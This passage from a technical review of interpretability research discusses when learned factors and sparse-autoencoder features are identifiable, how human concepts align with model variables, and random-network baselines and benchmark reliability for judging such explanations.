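Without labels, there was no reliable way to recognise a lucky run, because reconstruction error and other label-free measures showed no consistent relationship with disentanglement. Choosing the settings on a labelled set of images and reusing them elsewhere didn't help much either. On the same images and with the same score, the chosen settings did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on different images, and to 54.9% when the score was also different, which is only slightly better than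 chance. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an extended version with over 14,000 models, adds that the scores don't always agree about which representations are disentangled.

### Assumptions that make the answer unique

One solution is to record something extra about each input. Suppose the tomatoes come from two greenhouses, and we know which greenhouse each picture shows. In the first, size and colour both have a variance of 1. In the second, the variance of size is 4 and the variance of colour is still 1, so u and v each have a variance of 2.5. Their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, which gives a correlation of −0.6. The original axes are independent in both greenhouses, but the rotated ones are independent only in the first. If both variances had risen by the same factor, the rotated axes would also have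 been independent in both greenhouses, and we could not have distinguished them from the original axes this way.

The extra label doesn't have to describe size or colour. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) credits Hyvärinen and colleagues with showing in 2019 that such labels can identify factors even after nonlinear mixing. The factors must be independent once we know the label, and the label must affect them strongly enough.

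*Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) reviews similar results for factors that influence one another. Some recover the factors except for their order and scale. Others also leave undetermined a separate monotone transformation of each factor, which stretches its values unevenly but preserves their ranking.

Another approach restricts how the factors can affect the data. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, assume that each factor changes the data in its own direction, perpendicular to those of the others:

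(∂x/∂zᵢ) · (∂x/∂zⱼ) = 0 for i ≠ j

where x is the observation and zᵢ and zⱼ are two of the factors. Suppose that size and colour meet this condition, and that a small change in colour alters the pixels three times as much as an equal change in size. For the rotated axes, the product is (3² − 1²)/2 = 4, so the condition rules them out. If the two effects were equally strong, the product would be 0 and the rotated axes would also pass.

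Even unequal effects don't always show which concepts a model has learned. We can describe a ball's position on a field by how far along and across it is, or by its distance and angle from the centre. Moving outwards is perpendicular to moving around the centre, so both descriptions meet the condition. Simon and colleagues therefore also require every combination of factor values to be possible. On a rectangular field, any position along it can occur with any position across it, but the greatest distances from the centre occur only towards the corners, which rules out distance and angle.

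The factors can still be correlated. High places are usually cold, for example, but someone can heat a room on a mountain. With these two assumptions and some technical ones, Simon and colleagues prove that the factors are unique, except that they can be reordered and each can be stretched separately. In tests on artificial data that met the assumptions, models trained with a penalty for overlapping effects often came close to recovering the true factors. Models without the penalty fitted the data equally well but didn't recover them.

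This may explain why VAEs often disentangle simple images in spite of the theorem. A standard VAE adds random noise to each latent number separately, and earlier research had shown that this pushes the numbers' effects towards being perpendicular. Simon and colleagues replaced this noise with a more flexible kind that doesn't do this, but kept the pressure towards independence. One disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3D Shapes and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites, so the pressure towards independence can't explain the VAE's success by itself.

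Some assumptions only let us separate groups of factors, not individual ones. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) identifies sets of latent dimensions that belong together, using only how the factors act on the data and not how they are distributed. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) compares the factors that affect different parts of the data. In a video, for instance, such a method could separate the factors that affect both the picture and the sound from those that affect only one, without separating the shared factors from each other.

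### A general test for uniqueness

The same problem arises when SAEs and similar tools extract concepts from a network's activations rather than directly from images or text. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) describes this task with a two-part model. The concept distribution specifies how often each combination of concepts occurs. The mixing kernel is the rule, possibly with some randomness, that turns concepts into activations. Both are unknown, and researchers observe only the activations.

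Randomness creates an ambiguity of its own. Suppose an activation is on half of the time. The concept behind it could be present half of the time and always turn the activation on, or it could be present three quarters of the time and turn it on in two thirds of those cases. Squires and Ravikumar therefore restrict the ways in which randomness can enter. Their main theorem then gives a test:

1. List the ways of transforming the concepts that leave their distribution within the assumptions.
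2. List the transformations that a change in the mixing rule could undo, with the new rule still within the assumptions.
3. If only harmless transformations appear on both lists, the concepts are identifiable.

In the tomato example, the first list contains every rotation, because rotated Gaussians are still independent. The second also contains every rotation if the mixing can be any reversible linear rule. Excluding Gaussian concepts removes the harmful rotations from the first list. The framework covers several familiar cases:

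| Assumed about the concepts | Assumed about the mixing | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Any reversible rule | Nearly everything, including nonlinear mixtures |
| Independent, each with variance 1 | Reversible and linear | Possibly any rotation or reflection |
| The same, with at most one Gaussian | Reversible and linear | Order and sign |
| At most s active at once | Linear, with any 2s directions linearly independent | Order and scale |

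(For the third case, Squires and Ravikumar list only the order, but reversing a concept's sign also stays within the assumptions.)

The last case is an idealised SAE. Directions are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. On the clock face with arrows pointing to 12, 4 and 8, any two arrows are linearly independent, so the condition holds if only one feature is present at a time. With two features at a time, the condition requires four linearly independent arrows, but a clock face can have at most two. For example, the arrows for 12 and 4 at full strength add up to (0.87, 0.5), which is also the arrow for 8 at a strength of −1. SAEs usually forbid negative strengths, which removes this ambiguity, but the arrows for 2, 6 and 10 would still describe the face equally well.

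Ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce the condition on the directions, so ordinary SAEs lack the guarantee. This fits the finding that SAEs trained from different seeds learn different items. Researchers can check after training whether a particular dictionary meets the condition. However, the theorem also assumes that the model can match the distribution of activations exactly, while real SAEs leave some reconstruction error. Squires and Ravikumar leave open what one can conclude when no model of the assumed kind fits.

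### Concepts as log-probabilities

Instead of assuming that activations are sums of concepts, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to derive a similar formula from next-token prediction. They suppose that hidden concepts, each with a limited number of values, generate both a text and its next token. Tense, sentiment and topic would be examples. If a language model has learned to predict the next token perfectly, then approximately

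h ≈ Aℓ + b

Here h is the activation from which the model computes its token probabilities, and ℓ lists the natural log probability of each value of each concept, given the text so far. A is a fixed table of weights and b is a constant. Suppose a text is in the past tense with probability 0.9 and has a plural subject with probability 0.1. The log probabilities are about −0.1 and −2.3. If A takes their sum and difference, the activation contains −2.4 and 2.2, and neither number represents tense or plurality alone.

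The derivation depends on several assumptions about the text and the model:

- The next token depends on the text only through the concepts.
- The vectors that the model uses to score different tokens vary in every direction of the layer.
- The text leaves almost no doubt about any of the concepts.
- Any two tokens, considered on their own, suggest almost the same concepts.

Liu and colleagues consider these conditions mild, but some look hard to meet. If a story mentions a character with an invented name, that name may be the next token, so the name would have to count as a concept. The last condition is more doubtful. "Hello" and "bonjour" suggest different languages, and language is surely a concept. One large difference of this kind is enough to violate the condition, even if each token relates to only a few concepts, as Liu and colleagues argue.

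Even if the formula holds, recovering ℓ means undoing an unknown mixture, so the problem of uniqueness returns. This problem is worse when there are more concept values than latent dimensions. Liu and colleagues add the assumption that few concepts are active at once, and train a network much like an SAE. One difference is that they convert the log-probabilities back to something like probabilities before applying the sparsity penalty, because a log-probability of 0 means that a concept is certainly present, whereas a strength of 0 in an SAE means that an item is absent.

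They tested the method on pairs of texts that differ in a single concept, covering 27 concepts, and compared the extracted values with estimates from classifiers trained on labelled pairs. Across several small language models, the average correlations were about 0.70–0.80 for the best version of the method and 0.60–0.70 for SAEs. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, the differences between the method and SAEs were not statistically significant. On eight tasks where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, the method nearly always did better than SAEs.

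These results suggest that the method is useful, but they are only indirect evidence for the theory. A method can extract concepts better than an SAE even if the assumptions that inspired it are false.

### Whose concepts?

Most of these theorems concern the factors that generated the data, which may not be the concepts people use. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of an apple that looks ripe because of biological processes most people know little about. People describe the apple as red, which is not one of those causes but is easy to see and useful to know. Concepts also differ between people. "Intraepithelial" (within a surface layer of tissue) may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient.

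Marconato and colleagues therefore define interpretability as a relationship between two sets of variables, the machine's and a particular person's. Imagine that the person has a knob for each of their concepts and a display of the machine's variables. They turn one knob at a time, see what changes, and try to give the machine's variables the names of their own concepts. The two sets are aligned if every machine variable M that the person is supposed to understand has the form

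M = μ(H, N)

where H is one of the person's concepts and N is random noise. This requires that:

- M responds to only one knob and stays the same when the person turns the others.
- On average, M either always rises or always falls as the person turns that knob up.

The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, which is not enough for alignment. Suppose a latent number depends only on temperature, but is 3 at 0 °C, 1 at 10 °C, 4 at 20 °C and 2 at 30 °C. It is perfectly disentangled, but someone who had seen these four values couldn't guess its value at 40 °C. Aligned variables can't have the leakage found in concept bottleneck models, because each carries information about only one concept.

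The rotated tomato axes are not aligned for someone who thinks in terms of size and colour, because changing either one changes both u and v. But tomatoes become larger and redder as they ripen, so a grower might have a single concept, ripeness, that matches u quite well. The pictures are equally consistent with both pairs of axes, so which pair counts as aligned can depend on the concepts a person already uses.

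Some concepts need more than one number. Marconato and colleagues allow a model to mix related variables, such as the two coordinates of an object's position, as long as a person can follow the conversion. This could cover the circle of weekdays. It would not cover a mixture of "nose shape" and "sky colour", even a reversible one. Whether a person can follow a conversion is a psychological question, so researchers would have to test it with users.

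Concepts can also affect one another. People know that heating a piece of metal changes its colour. If someone turns up the temperature and the model's variable for colour doesn't change, they would be wrong to call that variable "colour".

### From theorem to trained model

If a uniqueness theorem's assumptions hold, every solution that fits the data perfectly contains the same factors, apart from the differences that the theorem allows. In the greenhouse example, any such solution with a linear mixture of independent factors would contain size and colour, but they wouldn't be labelled. Someone would still have to look at the pictures and recognise what each factor does, and this might fail for a concept like those that grandmasters studied in AlphaZero's games.

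The assumptions are also hard to check, because they concern factors that nobody observes. The data can sometimes refute them. If every linear unmixing leaves the latent numbers dependent, a linear mixture of independent factors can't have produced the data. But latent numbers that are independent may still not be the original factors, since the rotated tomato axes are independent too.

In *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, Cui and Xu (2026) study statistical models in which the distribution of the latent factors is unknown. They prove that exact uniqueness fails almost everywhere, but that the remaining ambiguity is small. Researchers may still be able to estimate the model reliably when there are many observed variables.

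For a trained network, researchers can at least measure whether separate training runs agree. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, call this agreement statistical identifiability and distinguish it from structural identifiability, which is a match with the true factors behind the data. Two copies of a network could agree perfectly because both had learned u and v.

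Researchers compared two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, after matching their latent spaces in several ways. The average distance between matching activations, as a share of the latent space's diameter, was 0.219 when they could only reorder the dimensions. It fell to 0.150 with the best rotation and 0.131 with the best linear map. ICA, which they applied without using the pairing between the runs, lowered it to 0.202, achieving about a quarter of the best rotation's improvement over reordering. For some networks trained to fill in hidden parts of their inputs, ICA achieved nearly 60% of that improvement. Much of the disagreement between runs therefore comes from the choice of axes, but ICA resolves only part of it.

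The axes that ICA finds can still be useful. Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to a network for microscope images of cells, and trained classifiers to detect whether researchers had altered a particular gene. For all six genes, the AUROC was 0.02–0.04 higher with the ICA axes than with randomly rotated ones, although both contained the same information. This suggests the ICA axes are closer to the real biological factors, but the classifiers would benefit from any axes that concentrate the relevant information in a few latent numbers, because they process one number at a time.

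As with probes, even a perfect match between the learned representation and the factors that generated the data would show only that people can read those factors from the network, not that the network uses them.

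## Explanations that also fit random networks

A label can fit a latent unit well without reflecting anything the network learned. Researchers compare many units with many descriptors, so some pairs match by chance. An untrained network can also preserve structure from its input. Researchers can check for both problems by running the same method on a system with random parts and seeing whether the explanations get worse.

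### Matches by chance

Suppose we compare each of a layer's 1,000 units with 50 descriptors on 300 sentences, and no unit has any real connection to any descriptor. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about 2,500 of the 50,000 comparisons will still look significant. If the descriptors are independent, each unit has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of matching none of them, so about 92% of the units will get at least one label. The strongest correlation will typically be about 0.25.

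The simplest remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. A match then counts only if its p-value is below one in a million, which here requires a correlation of about 0.28.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and asked it to judge their emotions. They deliberately used a standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of comparisons, and it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. Méloux and colleagues got a similar result from BERT, an early language model, after giving it random weights. Some components of its activations correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive, though the researchers don't expect these correlations to remain significant after a correction.

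When a language model writes the labels, nobody can count the comparisons, because the model chooses each label from an enormous number of possible sentences after seeing the data. Testing the finished label on new passages avoids this problem, but a label that passes may still reflect a regularity in the text unrelated to the network's training.

### What survives random weights

A network with random weights still gives the word "terrible" the same starting vector every time. If we average the activations over a review, the result partly depends on which words the review contains, so a probe can learn which words go with bad reviews.

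Méloux and colleagues trained probes for sentiment on each layer of BERT and of 100 copies with random weights. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. With probes for parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

In a third test, they used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. They compared the trained model with a version that kept the trained input embeddings but had randomised layers after them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell only to 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, but most of what the probe could read was already in the embeddings.

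### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of check on sparse autoencoders. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a copy with random weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
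- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, in which the trained model received new random numbers in place of each token's embedding, so the same word looked different every time

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE. A judge model then used each description to decide whether the words highlighted in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also often similar. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

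The labels for the random models may have been accurate. If an item fires only on the word "Colorado", "the word Colorado" is an accurate label, even if the network has learned nothing about Colorado.

Features from the trained and random models did differ in how many different tokens activated them. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 if a feature fires on one token and about 3 if it fires equally on 20. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. In the random models it stayed low, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. But the control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract.

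The researchers suggest two explanations for the similar scores. One is that text already consists of sparse features, and random layers preserve them. Suppose "tennis" is the direction (1, 0) and "victory" is (0, 1), and a random layer turns these into (2, 1) and (−1, 3). A headline with tennis at strength 4 and victory at strength 3 enters as (4, 3) and leaves as (5, 13), which is 4 × (2, 1) + 3 × (−1, 3). The layer has changed both directions, but the headline is still a sum of the same two features at the same strengths, so an SAE could find them in the output of an untrained layer.

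The other explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. When Heap and colleagues passed data through a small random network, even pure noise became almost as easy to describe with a few active items as data they had built from sparse features. Their toy experiments give some support to both explanations but don't show which matters more in language models.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

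Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, but researchers can make artificial activations from features they choose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features and summed about 20 of them to make each activation. They set four types of SAE to the correct number of features and the correct level of sparsity.

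When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features, and one of them recovered only 3. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. At these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without learning the rest.

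These features occurred independently, which is unrealistic. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger artificial dataset whose features are correlated and form hierarchies. Korznikov and colleagues tested the same four types on it. With 20 active items, TopK's directions had an average similarity of 0.64 to the true ones. The other three types reached only 0.31–0.44, yet still explained 77–84% of the variance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that a more flexible design improved its reconstructions by exploiting interference between overlapping features, without learning the features themselves.

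### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations, mainly from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. Heap and colleagues had randomised the language model and trained the SAE normally. Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the trained language model and fixing part of the SAE at random values. The results for one type of SAE were:

| SAE | What was random | What it still learned | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
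|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Only the starting weights | Everything | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | Each item's direction | When each item is active, and how strongly | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each item's starting direction | The same, plus turns of up to 37° from the start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | The weights that compute each item's score | Activation thresholds and directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

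The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most useful feature for a concept. In causal editing, the researchers try to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, measured by how well descriptions predicted activations, and the fully trained ones scored 0.90.

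The paper's claim that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is a little too strong. Its main comparisons use whichever baseline did best on each measure (0.69 against 0.72 for the SAEs on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing), and no single baseline did best on both. Across the models and layers tested, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The frozen encoder was also much less interpretable, with only about 30% of its items scoring above 0.7.

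The editing score also has a high floor in some models. In Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, but scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing can get a score of about 0.5.

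Even so, the results show that an item's label reveals little about its direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance below 10⁻³⁰⁰ that any of their 73,728 random directions lies within 37° of a given feature's direction. The soft-frozen SAE therefore almost certainly didn't contain the model's own feature directions, if the model has any. It could still learn to activate an item on, for example, expressions about deadlines. The label "deadlines" would then correctly describe when the item is active, but wouldn't show that the model represents deadlines along that item's direction.

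### Whether the benchmarks can tell good from bad

These comparisons depend on benchmarks that may be unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the most widely used collection of such benchmarks.

He first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, then calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference can be distinguished from random variation. For the usual single-item probing test, this threshold was 0.035. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller, so one run of each SAE could not have shown that it was real. For a newer version of the test, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, the threshold was 0.004.

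Two of the measures failed more basic checks. Spurious correlation removal trains a deliberately biased classifier, deletes the SAE items related to the bias, and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the items related to one category and checks whether this harms that category's classifier more than the others. In some standard settings, both scores fell as the SAEs received more training.

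Chanin also tried these measures on artificial data with known features. He included a perfect SAE, which had the true directions and activated each item exactly when its feature was present. It scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal. Targeted probe perturbation scores were essentially uncorrelated with how well the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. Probing scores tracked this match, but many SAEs scored above 99% on simple features even though their average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

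The newer probing test was the most reliable of the six, but it still separated similar SAEs poorly. On several other measures, the best of four variants of one design was different for each of three training seeds. Chanin couldn't check the interpretability and causal editing scores against known features, because both require real language. Partly random SAEs did well on both, so the validity of these scores remains an open question.

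### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. They would then report how uncertain the result is and test it against specific alternatives.

To test whether a result depends on training, they run the same method on B random versions of the network and calculate

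p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

For example, if a probe is 80% accurate on the trained network and 3 of 100 random versions reach at least 80%, then p = 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random versions are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained network.

The choice of random version determines what the test shows. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered. Randomising everything except the trained embeddings tests whether the later layers added anything. Randomly rotating the latent space tests whether the chosen axes are special, and takes almost no computing time.

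Beating a random network is weak evidence for an explanation, because several incompatible explanations may all do so. Méloux and colleagues give an example in which a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If we switch off B, the output is still always correct, so A seems to explain the behaviour. But if we switch off A instead, B seems to explain it. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, since the two are equally simple. Setting either unit alone to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, so both units matter and neither explanation is right.

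Finding the right intervention is harder in a real network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied very small networks, including one that computes whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, and found many incompatible explanations that met strict causal criteria. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that fit equally well. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant only to produce hypotheses, so their standard doesn't conflict with using SAEs for discovery.

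### What random baselines can and can't rule out

A high score from a random baseline doesn't prove that the trained network's features are meaningless, because the baseline may contain real structure. Some of Heap and colleagues' random models kept their trained embeddings, and all of them processed real text. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs took activations from a fully trained model as input. Both groups criticize the scores, but neither concludes that SAEs learn nothing.

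Other measures separate trained networks from random ones better. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their stability experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although the descriptions could still score highly. For the trained GPT-2, GPT-5 could tell stable features from unstable ones 88% of the time from the descriptions alone. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as a fork, aren't necessarily rare the way words are.

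The strongest reply is that researchers can intervene on a trained model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that a good automatic label separates the texts that activate a feature from those that don't, but doesn't confirm that the feature has any causal role. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in Claude's activations tested for such a role. A random network couldn't pass that test because it can't answer the question about legs.

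But causal tests need baselines too. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counted the SAE items with a noticeable estimated effect on a model's output. A trained SAE had 328. Replacing its directions with random ones still left 225, and replacing its encoder with a random one raised the count to 3,040, because nearly every item became active. Having an effect is therefore weak evidence compared with having a specific effect that was predicted in advance from the label, as in the spider example.

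### Controls for a claim about a latent unit

A claim that a unit represents a particular concept should pass these checks:

1. The researchers state how many units and descriptors they compared, and the label still fits on new data.
2. The label fits better than labels from the same method on a network with random weights, including one that keeps the trained embeddings.
3. If the unit comes from a learned dictionary, it does better than units from a dictionary with random directions or a random encoder.
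4. The unit, or at least the group of directions it belongs to, reappears when the researchers train again from another seed.
5. Changing the unit changes the output in the way the label predicts, and more than an equally large change in a random direction does.
6. The difference from each baseline is larger than the benchmark's own noise.
7. The researchers report any other explanation that passes the same tests.
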